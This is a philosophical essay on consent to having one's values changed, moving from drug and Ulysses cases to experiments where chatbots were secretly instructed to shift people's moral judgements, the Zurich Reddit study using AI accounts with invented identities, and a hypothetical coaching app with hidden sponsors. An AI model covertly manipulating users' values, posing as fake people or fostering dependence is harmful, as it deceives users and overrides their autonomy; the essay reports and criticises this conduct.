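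Suppose the doctor had given him the opposite drug, one that made him so devoted to the campaign that he lost interest in his children. He would have rated this change 4 beforehand too, and 9 afterwards. Since he would have approved of either drug, his approval doesn't show that she chose the right one. The aliens in *Three Worlds Collide* could likewise promise, correctly, that humans would be glad of the change.

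Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. The man had strongly opposed adopting, but he comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. This is a problem for a test proposed by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes their test if the people nudged would judge themselves better off as a result. The government passes, though it seems to have violated the man's autonomy.

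Later regret is no more reliable than later approval. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Cheragh, who is considering writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would regret having written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would regret not writing it. Her regret after writing the novel wouldn't show that writing it was a mistake, any more than the campaigner's later approval shows that the doctor was right to lie.

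His approval still has some value. If he always wanted to sleep better and see more of his children, his report that he now does both is evidence that the change was good by his old standards. The doctor would learn more by asking what has changed in his life than by asking whether he is glad.

### Three ways to repair the argument

Someone who wants to defend the argument could count later approval only when it meets a further condition. Two well-known cases help test the possible conditions. In one, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. He does beg, and once the ship has passed he is glad they ignored him.

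*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the other case, which is Derek Parfit's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he asks, and she refuses.

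#### The process must not have caused the approval

This condition gives the right result for Ulysses. The ropes kept him on the ship, but he is glad of them because he wants to live, as he did before. The condition also excludes the campaigner's approval, because the drug produced it.

But the condition excludes far too much if applied strictly. Parents, for example, restrict their children and also teach them the values that later lead the children to approve of those restrictions. Chwang thinks we should distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate ways of causing approval, and that brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's rational processes. He adds that if a brainwashed person had an opinion beforehand, that opinion surely counts for more than the later one. He leaves others to work out the rest of the distinction.

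The nobleman's case shows why the line between legitimate and illegitimate changes is hard to draw. If he gave up socialism after years of argument with his tenants, his new outlook came from his own reasoning. If he simply got used to comfort, it is less clear whether the process was legitimate, even though nobody did anything to his mind.

#### The earlier self must have wanted to change

An addict who hated his craving had a higher-order preference for losing it, which would explain why his later approval carries more weight than the campaigner's. Ulysses had a similar preference, since he never wanted the song to move him. The young nobleman had a higher-order preference against changing, which supports his wife's refusal.

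Pettigrew doubts that higher-order preferences have this authority. They often change along with the preferences they are about, so the middle-aged nobleman may be pleased that he no longer cares about socialism. And when a person's preferences conflict with his higher-order ones, it isn't obvious which he should change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang could try to change his values by spending time with a friend who balances the two well, or he could stop wishing he were different.

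These are objections to using higher-order preferences to decide what is rational. They are weaker when the question is whether the change suited the person by a standard he already had. But a person can want a change without permitting it. For example, an addict who longs to lose his craving hasn't given his sister permission to put a drug in his tea to remove it.

#### Both selves must agree

Requiring approval both before and after the change protects the campaigner, whose earlier self rated the change at 4. The requirement works for Ulysses only if we ignore what he says while he can hear the song. That seems reasonable, because his wish to be untied lasts only a few minutes. Pettigrew observes that people are readier to side with someone's earlier preferences against a brief temptation than against a lasting change. The nobleman's new outlook is lasting, and his two selves disagree,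 so his wife can't use the approval requirement to decide which of them to obey.

Even if a person prefers a change both before and after it, the change may not be good for them. In an example from Pettigrew (2022), *Nudging for changing selves*, a person rates becoming a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. After becoming a parent, they would rate the two lives at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, but it would leave them valuing their life very little, while remaining child-free would leave them with only a slight regret.

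### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife is right to refuse. He holds that psychological connectedness, such as shared memories and aims, is what matters in a person's survival, and that it comes in degrees. If the young man's ideals were essential to him, we can describe the middle-aged man as a different self. The wife made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it. Since he no longer exists, she is like someone who made a promise to a friend who then died.

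Beck objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. Parfit holds that a promise can bind only the person who makes it. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the land that this other self would inherit. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so she may no longer be the woman who made the promise. Beck adds that if the change in her husband is like a death, she is his widow, but the document gives the power to revoke it to his wife.

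A less extreme view is that the middle-aged man is still largely the same person. He keeps many of his memories and projects, so he keeps some authority to release his wife from her promise. Beck thinks this view is possible but leaves the outcome uncertain.

Sympathy for the peasants may also affect how readers judge the case. Suppose a selfish young landowner fears he will grow generous and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. Many people who admire the Russian's wife would want this wife to break her promise. If so, they are siding with the better ideals rather than the earlier self.

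Neither case shows that an earlier self may make every decision for a later one. Ulysses binds himself for an hour against a wish he will soon be glad he resisted, whereas the nobleman binds his later self for life, even though that later self may have changed his mind after careful thought.

### Weighing past, present and future values

Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person should not simply side with one self against the others. He compares a person to a company run by a succession of chief executives, each of whom decides on behalf of them all. Whoever is in charge now should use present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but a weighted average of the values held at different times. If an option has a certain outcome, its value is

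w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where each u is the rating that one self gives to the outcome, each w is the weight given to that self, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the chooser works out this value for each possibility and then takes the probabilities into account in the usual way.

Suppose the campaigner had known all about the drug and used this method, counting one self before the decision and one after. If he stays as he is, both selves rate his life at 8, so staying is worth 8. If he takes the drug, his earlier self rates the result at 4 and his later self at 9. With equal weights, taking it is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, so he should refuse. He should take the drug only if his later self gets more than 80% of the weight.

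The campaigner's later self would rate his old life a 3, but that rating doesn't enter the calculation, because he would give it only after taking the drug, when he no longer has the old life. This is why Pettigrew rejects "I'll be glad I did it" as a reason for a choice. That reason judges both lives by the later self's values, but the person should judge each life by the values they would have while living it, together with the values they have now.

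Pettigrew gives no formula for the weights, but he thinks people are obliged to give each of their selves at least some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self the decision will particularly affect. Beyond that, they are free to favour selves they feel close to. The campaigner could therefore give little weight to a self who doesn't care about evictions, though he couldn't usually ignore that self altogether.

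The 2022 article applies this method to nudges. A government may nudge someone towards a choice if the person's combined ratings favour it both before and after. Suppose someone rates being child-free at 12 and being a parent at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting a child. If their present ratings get three quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for remaining child-free. The government may then nudge them to adopt.

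This result is worrying when someone designs a change to win approval. If a drug made the campaigner rate his new life at 128 instead of 9, he should take it as long as his later self had more than about 3% of the weight. The more ecstatic a drug makes people about its effects, the stronger the case for taking it under this method. Pettigrew could reply that the campaigner may give almost no weight to a later self so unlike him, but whether he should take the drug then depends on very small differences in a weight that few people have ever thought about. It also depends on whether a rating of 128 means the same to both selves, and people who have just taken a euphoric drug may use the scale differently.

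The method could help the campaigner decide whether to take the drug, but it is less useful to the doctor, who would still need his permission even if the drug scored well. Unlike someone who has been nudged, he can't choose otherwise if he doesn't know what is in his pills.

### New consent based on preferences formed under pressure

Besides judging what has already happened, the changed person may agree to something new because of his new preferences. For example, the campaigner, now calm and indifferent to evictions, may agree to another year of the drug.

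In his essay on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew argues that whether such consent is effective depends on how the preferences were formed. The child who grew up to give away ornaments was safer sincerely having the unselfish preferences the family demanded than pretending to have them, because someone who pretends may slip up. The threat of punishment left the child little room to decide.

In another of Pettigrew's cases, a person whose illness will leave them unable to work agrees to an experimental operation that might cure or kill them. They grew up in a society where films, schools, politicians and parents all taught that only a productive life has value, and they came to want such a life because they believed this. Nobody threatened them, and they had room to make up their own mind, but they lacked the resources to do so, such as other ways of thinking about a life without work. Pettigrew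 thinks their consent isn't completely effective, and that a surgeon who operates will not have acted well.

Holt had a first child under pressure from society and a partner, then consented to a second, and Pettigrew accepts that consent. Looking after the first child changed how Holt saw parenting. Games that had seemed dull and repetitive came to seem like a way to bond, and correcting the child's behaviour like a way to help the child discover who they were. Pettigrew compares this to a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, in which a woman thinks her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified but, after reflecting more carefully, comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Holt and the woman in the story both changed their views by paying attention to what they were judging.

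#### Whether attention leaves more room

Pettigrew is right that attention can change someone's mind without deciding the result in advance. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example might have looked more closely and found that her daughter-in-law really was vulgar. A child whose family punishes every selfish wish has no chance to reach the opposite conclusion.

It is less clear that Holt had this opportunity. Holt attended to the child every day, but never to the life they would have had without one. A parent who has concluded that the games are dull still has to play them the next morning, and so has a strong incentive to find something in them to love. This looks like coming to want what one can't avoid, another mechanism that Pettigrew mentions. A society that punishes childless people probably also punishes parents who say they regret having children.

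To test whether attention left Holt free, we could ask whether Holt could have looked just as closely, kept the old view, and said so without serious consequences. If Holt's friends would have listened and other parents had admitted to finding it dull, Holt's new preferences are a good basis for consent. If everyone would have treated disappointment as a moral failing, Holt's position is closer to that of the child in the ornament case. This test makes Pettigrew's distinction a matter of degree, which fits his view that the ornament owner's consent has some force but not full force.

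Even if Holt's consent to a second child is fully effective, it doesn't excuse the pressure to have the first. Holt's partner was wrong to apply that pressure, however much Holt loves the first child.

The surgeon can't decide what to do just by judging the patient's consent defective, either. Refusing to operate would leave the patient to become incapacitated in a society that despises people who can't work. If the patient lacks other ways of thinking, the surgeon could arrange for them to meet people who live well with the same illness, and then ask again. The patient might still choose the operation, but would have a better basis for the choice.

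The campaigner's agreement to another year of the drug has a weaker basis than Holt's consent. The campaigner stopped caring about evictions because the drug weakened his concern directly, not because he looked at them more closely. His willingness to continue is also partly an effect of the drug.

### What the right to withdraw is worth

The campaigner can stop taking the drug whenever he likes, but the drug has removed the concern that would have made him stop. His doctor therefore can't treat his continued use as strong evidence that he would still permit the treatment if he had his original values.

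The doctor could rely on a note like the one the campaigner wrote before his psilocybin sessions, which gave losing interest in evictions as a reason to stop. Chwang reports the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's suggestion that earlier consent can override a later refusal if the person explicitly meant it to. In his note, the campaigner instead tells the doctor to disregard his later consent. Following the note is easier to justify than following Ulysses' order, because the doctor only has to stop treating the campaigner, while Ulysses' crew have to restrain a man who is begging to be released.

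But stopping the drug isn't always neutral. If his old concern for evictions would return without it, the doctor would be changing his preferences a second time, with permission from his earlier note but against his present wishes. It would help if the note said how long it applied. A man who has lived contentedly with his new values for ten years has built friendships and plans on them, and a decision he made before then has less authority over how he lives now.

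Agreements never to stop a treatment are harder to defend. Dworkin notes in *Paternalism* that the law won't uphold a contract for perpetual servitude, even one signed willingly. Someone who agreed to take a values-altering drug for life, and authorised others to ignore every later objection, would be giving up a similar kind of control. If he later objects, he may be the only person able to tell that the treatment has gone wrong.

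If the drug wears off, the campaigner and his doctor could agree before he starts that he will take regular breaks from it. Every six months he would stop for long enough to recover his old concerns, look at how he has been living, and decide whether to go on. If he cares about evictions again and still chooses the drug, his agreement rests on the values that first made him hesitate. If he is appalled by the meetings he missed, he can use his right to withdraw while he still wants to. The doctor has to explain the plan before the first dose, because once the drug is working the campaigner may see no point in the breaks. If the change is permanent, breaks will not bring back his old concerns, so he can decide on the basis of those concerns only before he takes the drug.

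## Evidence that AI conversations change values, and what the users had agreed to

Someone talking to a chatbot may not know that whoever set it up wants to change their mind, whereas the campaigner knows he is taking a drug, even if he doesn't know all its effects. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, pushed people towards a moral or political view, and people's answers moved in the expected direction. It is less clear whether their values changed, or whether they had agreed to anyone trying to change them.

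### A chatbot with secret instructions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the behaviour again. Four of the conversations were about the behaviour, and the other four were about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the behaviours a third time.

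The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's ratings without revealing that it was doing so. If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, for example by asking about the pressure the manager was under. If the rating was below 5, it tried to raise it, for example by asking who else the behaviour might harm. If the rating was 5, it picked a direction at random.

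| Conversation | First rating | Just afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts in both directions were statistically significant, unlike the small changes after neutral chats. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from the ones people gave right after the conversation.

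The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where high and low ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them (regression to the mean). To check for this, the researchers looked separately at the high and low ratings in the neutral rounds. Neither group moved significantly during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect of persuasion looks real. But over the next two weeks the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell too, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between them, so the chatbot may account for only part of the leniency that remained. The neutral chats also never discussed the behaviour, so we can't tell whether a balanced discussion of it would have changed people's ratings as well.

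*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a design whose results are hard to explain by regression to the mean. The researchers built two chatbots, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and one that reasoned from what would produce the most well-being overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

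In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a larger benefit, and in the other half a similar act would bring less. Comparing someone's answers to the two halves gives separate estimates of how strongly they object to doing harm and favour the best outcome. The two groups started out alike. After the conversations, the people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on objecting to harm, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on favouring the best outcome. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These results are better evidence than the Hong Kong experiment's that such shifts last, but they suggest that the shifts fade over time.

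### What the participants knew

The Hong Kong researchers told participants to expect eight rounds of interaction and a questionnaire, taking about 55 minutes in total, and a short questionnaire two weeks later. Participants signed informed consent forms, and the researchers promised to use their data only for research and without their names. Nobody told participants that the chatbot would try to change their ratings, and the researchers turned away psychology students, who might have guessed the purpose. A university ethics committee approved the study, but the paper doesn't describe any debriefing, in which researchers explain a deception to participants afterwards.

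By signing, the students consented to talk to a chatbot and rate some scenarios. Whether that consent was valid depends partly on how much the hidden purpose would have mattered to them. On Dougherty's deal-breaker view, it was invalid for anyone who would have refused to talk to a chatbot meant to alter their moral judgements. Many students might not have minded, but Teng and colleagues don't report asking them. One more sentence on the form saying that the study would mislead participants about its purpose would have let anyone who minded leave.

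Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because they rated the two kinds of chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like a salesman and find him convincing while knowing that he is trying to persuade them. An earlier experiment, summarised in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, gives better evidence because it asked people directly whether they had been influenced. They read a statement by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and then judged a similar dilemma. Their answers tended to agree with the statement they had read, yet 80% said that it had not influenced them. Some of them may have been right, but probably not all.

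Participants in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues also gave informed consent, but the paper doesn't report whether they knew that each chatbot had a fixed moral outlook. The researchers warn that chatbots like theirs could be used for covert "moral engineering".

### Whether a warning helps

The Hong Kong paper cites an experiment by Cornell University researchers that casts doubt on whether telling people about the bias would remedy it. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them used an AI tool that suggested how to finish their sentences, which the researchers had biased towards one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant types "In my view", and the tool suggests that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional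 ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

On a five-point scale, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position than people who wrote without it. This was true even of those who accepted none. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had already found a similar effect among 1,506 people writing about whether social media is good for society.

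Warnings did not reduce the effect. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they tried telling people about the bias before and after the task, and "nothing helped". Science News compares the warning to notices that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If the wording was that general, the researchers warned people to look out for errors but did not tell them that someone had chosen which way to push them.

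This is evidence against relying on warnings to protect users from influence, but disclosure also lets people decide whether to go ahead. A patient whose doctor warned him about nausea may still feel sick, but that doesn't make his consent less valid. Similarly, someone who knows that a writing tool is biased and uses it anyway may have no complaint if it changes their opinion.

For that to work, the warning has to come before the person starts and include which way the tool is biased. It should also include the fact that knowing about the bias doesn't protect them from it. Most people who hear that a tool is biased will probably assume they can allow for the bias, as they would with a partisan newspaper. If they can't, they have misunderstood the risk even though they understood the warning's wording.

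Debriefing corrects participants' false beliefs about a study, but it may not reverse the study's effect on their attitudes. In the Cornell experiment, people's attitudes stayed where the tool had moved them, even after a later warning. If the same is true of moral judgements, a debriefing in Hong Kong would have told participants what had happened to them without undoing it.

### Persuasion on Reddit

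All these participants at least knew they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people without telling them, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' accounts posed as characters including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers checked each comment for harm before using it in the experiment, but did not tell the forum about the experiment until it was over. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

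The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas". The person who starts a discussion gives a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The accounts earned about one for every 13 comments. According to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The researchers took their preliminary findings offline and decided not to publish, so this figure never went through peer review.

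The forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds, but the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and users could reasonably expect others to follow the rules. If convention settles what a "yes" covers, as Tilton and Ichikawa think, these users had agreed to hear arguments from other people, but not to take part in an experiment with bots. The bots' invented life stories further weaken any defence of the experiment based on the users' request. Someone who changes their mind about how courts treat rape victims because a victim describes her own trial is relying on her having been there. If she doesn't exist, they have changed their mind because of made-up evidence.

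The university at first defended the project, saying that it yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that research participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of even low risks. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, objected in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the researchers had deliberately broken rules on which a community had built its trust.

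The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging". According to Swissinfo, it advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers did neither, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. But the university also said that it was not responsible and that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The researchers apologised, and the committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

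The forum's moderators disputed that the deception was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. A downloaded discussion can't show whether the person who started it would have changed their mind, so the Zurich researchers had some reason to want a live test. But the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The moderators could have announced that some accounts would belong to a study for the next few months, and users who disliked the idea could have stayed away.

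### Ordinary conversations

In all these experiments, someone had set the AI up to persuade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They used software that rates and groups conversations without showing researchers what any individual wrote.

Among other things, they measured "value judgment distortion potential", which a conversation has when the user hands a moral judgement over to the assistant. In some conversations, for example, the assistant called a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about. The researchers worry that the user will end up with a judgement that doesn't reflect their own values. They give the example of someone who knows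 that a forest is ecologically important but, while talking to an assistant, comes under pressure to adopt the view that economic needs should come first.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential for distorted value judgements must have been rarer, so it occurred in fewer than 1,500 conversations in the sample. Problems of all kinds were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. In conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why.

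These figures measure only a risk, because a transcript doesn't show what a user valued beforehand and seldom shows what they did next. Some users came back to say they regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, because the words weren't really theirs. Their regret suggests they still had their old values and had failed to act on them. Someone whose values had changed wouldn't feel this regret, so complaints will tend to miss the users whom the assistant changed most.

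Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that people may simply like to defer. Either way, someone who has just adopted the assistant's judgement is likely to approve of the conversation that led to it, so the ratings have the same weakness as the campaigner's later approval of his drug.

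The ratings also matter because companies train assistants partly with a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. When the researchers tested one on invented prompts, it sometimes favoured the reply with more potential for distortion. An assistant could therefore learn to make moral decisions for users without anyone at the company intending it. The company would then have no hidden motive to disclose, though it could still tell users about the tendency once it knew.

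It is hard to say what these users had agreed to. Someone who asks an assistant whether they were wrong to shout at their brother has asked for an opinion on that quarrel, but hasn't obviously agreed to a gradual change in how they judge anger. Sharma and colleagues think deference can do harm when people have not given informed consent to it. They don't think it is bad in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to defer.

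### Shifted ratings and changed values

The Hong Kong experiment doesn't show that talking to an AI changes people's values, although the study's senior author, Benjamin Becker, says in Ming Pao's *AI Era* that five minutes with one can alter a person's moral standards. Someone who rates the manager's favouritism at 8 before talking to the chatbot and 7 afterwards has changed their values only if they now mind favouritism less. They may instead be imagining a manager whose family put him under pressure, which is a change in their beliefs about the case. They may also be comparing him with worse people and using the scale differently, or giving the answer they think the researchers want.

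The participants' ratings of how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment also give some reason for doubt. Conversations that made participants more lenient about the behaviour did not significantly change these ratings. When the chatbot pushed for a stricter view, the ratings did rise, but only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Both points may be correct, but a person who had really come to care less about favouritism would probably want to punish it less.

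The dilemma experiments come closer to measuring values, because they look for a pattern across 20 cases. In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also asked 274 Americans about 11 policies that the chatbots had no instructions to discuss. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's objection to doing harm, which was associated with less support for almost every policy, from freedom to choose an abortion to compulsory military service. The other chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues think people who worry about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. Their analysis assumes that the stronger objection to harm caused the change in policy views, which random assignment of the chatbots can't establish by itself.

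If the effect is real, the conversations changed something more general than opinions about particular dilemmas. But people rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The earlier experiment followed people for two weeks but used the same dilemmas, so some may have remembered what they had said. A change in core preferences would have to last and extend to new questions, and neither experiment shows a change that does both.

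A better test would follow people for months and give them unfamiliar cases and choices that require a sacrifice, such as giving up part of their payment to report a cheat. It would also ask their friends whether they had changed, since friends may not see the changes people report in themselves, as with ayahuasca. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a modest claim about single sessions. We can infer very little from it about people who consult the same assistant every day for years, whose values might drift much further or not at all.

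The Hong Kong participants could still complain about the hidden purpose even if their values never changed. But if the wrong is worse the more people care about controlling what someone has altered, making participants half a point more lenient towards a nepotistic manager is a much less serious wrong than making the campaigner lose his cause.

An experiment that could detect a change in core preferences would have to risk causing one, and participants would first have to agree to that risk. Researchers could recruit people who already want a particular change, such as becoming slower to condemn others, and tell them which change the chatbot will encourage, withholding only its technique. The results might not apply to people who are happy with their values, who have the most to lose from a chatbot with secret instructions.

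## When an AI system or its operator may rely on a person's agreement

A company could sell this kind of change as a service. Suppose Marta subscribes to a coaching app built on a language model. She has resented her sister for years for missing their mother's funeral, and the coach offers to help her become more forgiving. The operator, meaning the company that deploys the coach and sets its aims, might defend its influence on her like this:

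1. Adults may authorise changes to their own values.
2. Marta authorised this change when she accepted the terms of service or asked for coaching.
3. She did so freely, and she knew what she was agreeing to.
4. The coach's influence on her is therefore permissible.

### Testing the argument

It is hard to deny that adults can usually authorise changes to their own values. Otherwise, an addict who hates his craving could not consent to therapy for it, and nobody could consent to a monk's training. The doubtful cases are agreements that would cover almost any result, and those in which the person tells others to ignore every later objection.

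The company may not always need Marta's consent. If the coach only gives her honest reasons that she can examine and reject, it probably infringes no right over her mind. This defence is stronger for a single conversation than for a coach that talks to her every evening for a year and praises her whenever she softens towards her sister, because the praise affects her whether or not her sister deserves forgiveness.

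Accepting terms of service is also very different from asking for help. Marta identifies a change she wants when she asks the coach to help her stop being angry with her sister, but not when she accepts terms that let the company "personalise your experience". Facebook relied on this kind of acceptance in an experiment published in 2014. *Constructive Alignment* recounts that changing what 689,003 people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The researchers treated these people's earlier acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this. People who had read the whole policy would still not have known that anyone planned to make their feeds gloomier.

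Even Marta's request to become more forgiving is ambiguous. She could let go of her anger but still think her sister did wrong, or she could stop thinking that missing a funeral matters. Someone who wants to be less angry might be horrified to no longer care about funerals. The coach has to find out which she means before relying on her agreement to either.

Whether she agreed freely and with enough information depends on how the company made the offer. But even if she did, the conclusion is too strong, because the company may also have duties to other people.

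### The same offer made in five ways

#### Openly, with a free refusal

Suppose the company tells Marta what the coach will try to change and how, warns her that the coaching may also affect how she judges other people, and lets her say no. If she already wishes she were less bitter, she can judge the results by that wish, and the company can rely on her agreement.

She is free to refuse only if she loses nothing by refusing and the company accepts her answer. If the coach repeats the offer every evening, she may eventually agree just to make it stop asking. The company should record her "no" and leave it to her to raise the subject again.

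#### On pain of losing the account

Suppose the company will close Marta's account and delete two years of conversations that she has used as a diary unless she accepts the forgiveness programme. The company is probably free to stop serving her when her subscription runs out, so on Wertheimer's rights-based baseline, the threat to close her account doesn't invalidate her consent. But she wrote much of the diary herself, and EU law entitles her to a copy of her personal data. If she agrees only to save the diary, her consent is invalid.

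The company could remove this penalty by letting her download her history before she decides. She might still have a complaint about losing the account, depending partly on what the service is for. An app that only coaches people in forgiveness can't serve someone who doesn't want to become more forgiving. But a general diary app could easily serve her without the programme, so the company would be using her attachment to the app to get her agreement.

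#### With a hidden sponsor

Suppose instead that an employers' association secretly pays for the programme, hoping that more forgiving employees will complain less about their bosses. By calling the product a coach, the company invites Marta to trust that the advice is for her benefit. It therefore has to tell her who is paying and what they hope to gain, and a line about "working with partners" isn't enough.

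Some sponsors' interests are closer to Marta's. A health insurer might sponsor the coach because it thinks less resentful people sleep better. Marta may not mind this, but the company can't decide that for her. The experiments with biased writing tools suggest that knowing about the sponsor won't make the coach less persuasive, but it will let her choose another coach before she starts.

#### With drift into values nobody mentioned

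Suppose there is no sponsor, and the coaching works: Marta rings her sister. Six months later, she also no longer minds when friends break their promises or when she breaks her own. Her consent to becoming more forgiving is still valid, but it didn't cover this change in how she feels about promises.

The company isn't at fault for every unexpected change. If Marta thought about her sister and decided that she had been too rigid about promises, she reached that view herself. But if, every time someone let her down, the coach told her that promises don't matter much, she may have absorbed the idea without considering it.

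The company is better placed to notice drift than a doctor with one patient because it holds all its users' conversations and could check them for patterns with software like that used by Sharma and colleagues. Lazenby and Gabriel hold that people can be responsible for not knowing something, and a company that could check for drift but doesn't seems to be a clear case. If the company finds drift, it should warn new users before they start and ask existing users whether they want to continue.

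#### With approval sought only afterwards

Finally, suppose the company runs the programme without telling Marta. When it later messages her to say that she has become more forgiving and to ask whether she wants to keep the change, she presses "Keep".

Pressing the button doesn't make the company's earlier actions permissible, and Marta's approval, like the campaigner's, partly results from the change. The alternative also isn't real, because the company can change the coach's instructions but can't give her back her old attitude. Her answer would count for more as permission to continue if the company told her everything it had hidden, stopped the programme for a few weeks, and then asked again.

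### Who has to tell the user

One company may train the language model behind a coach, another may deploy it under its own brand, and a third may pay for it, but Marta sees only the chat window.

An operator usually sets a model's aims in a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see these instructions. Claude should generally follow instructions, even odd ones, if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the operator.

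This policy is sensible for airlines, but an instruction to "encourage customers to let go of grievances" looks harmless too, and the coach can't tell from the wording that an employers' association is paying for it. The operator knows, so it has to tell Marta. It would help if the coach answered truthfully when she asked whether anyone had instructed it to change her views, but she will ask only if she is already suspicious.

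An aim can also come from training, without anyone writing it down. Suppose a developer trains a model to hold conversations that people come back to for months. If people who depend on its praise come back more often, training will favour replies that make them dependent, even if no one at the company intends this or would approve of it. An operator who rents the model may not know about this. The developer is in the best position to test for such effects, so it should test for them and give the results to operators, who can pass them on to users.

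Publishing a model's intended aims only partly solves this problem. Anthropic says that releasing its constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended and make informed choices. But Marta can't learn about an unintended effect from a list of intended behaviours. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also doubt that developers' stated aims are very informative, arguing in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that phrases such as "helpful, honest, and harmless" leave companies to decide what the words mean. Marta would learn more from a plain statement that people who discuss their families with this model tend to become more forgiving of them, if the developer had found that to be true.

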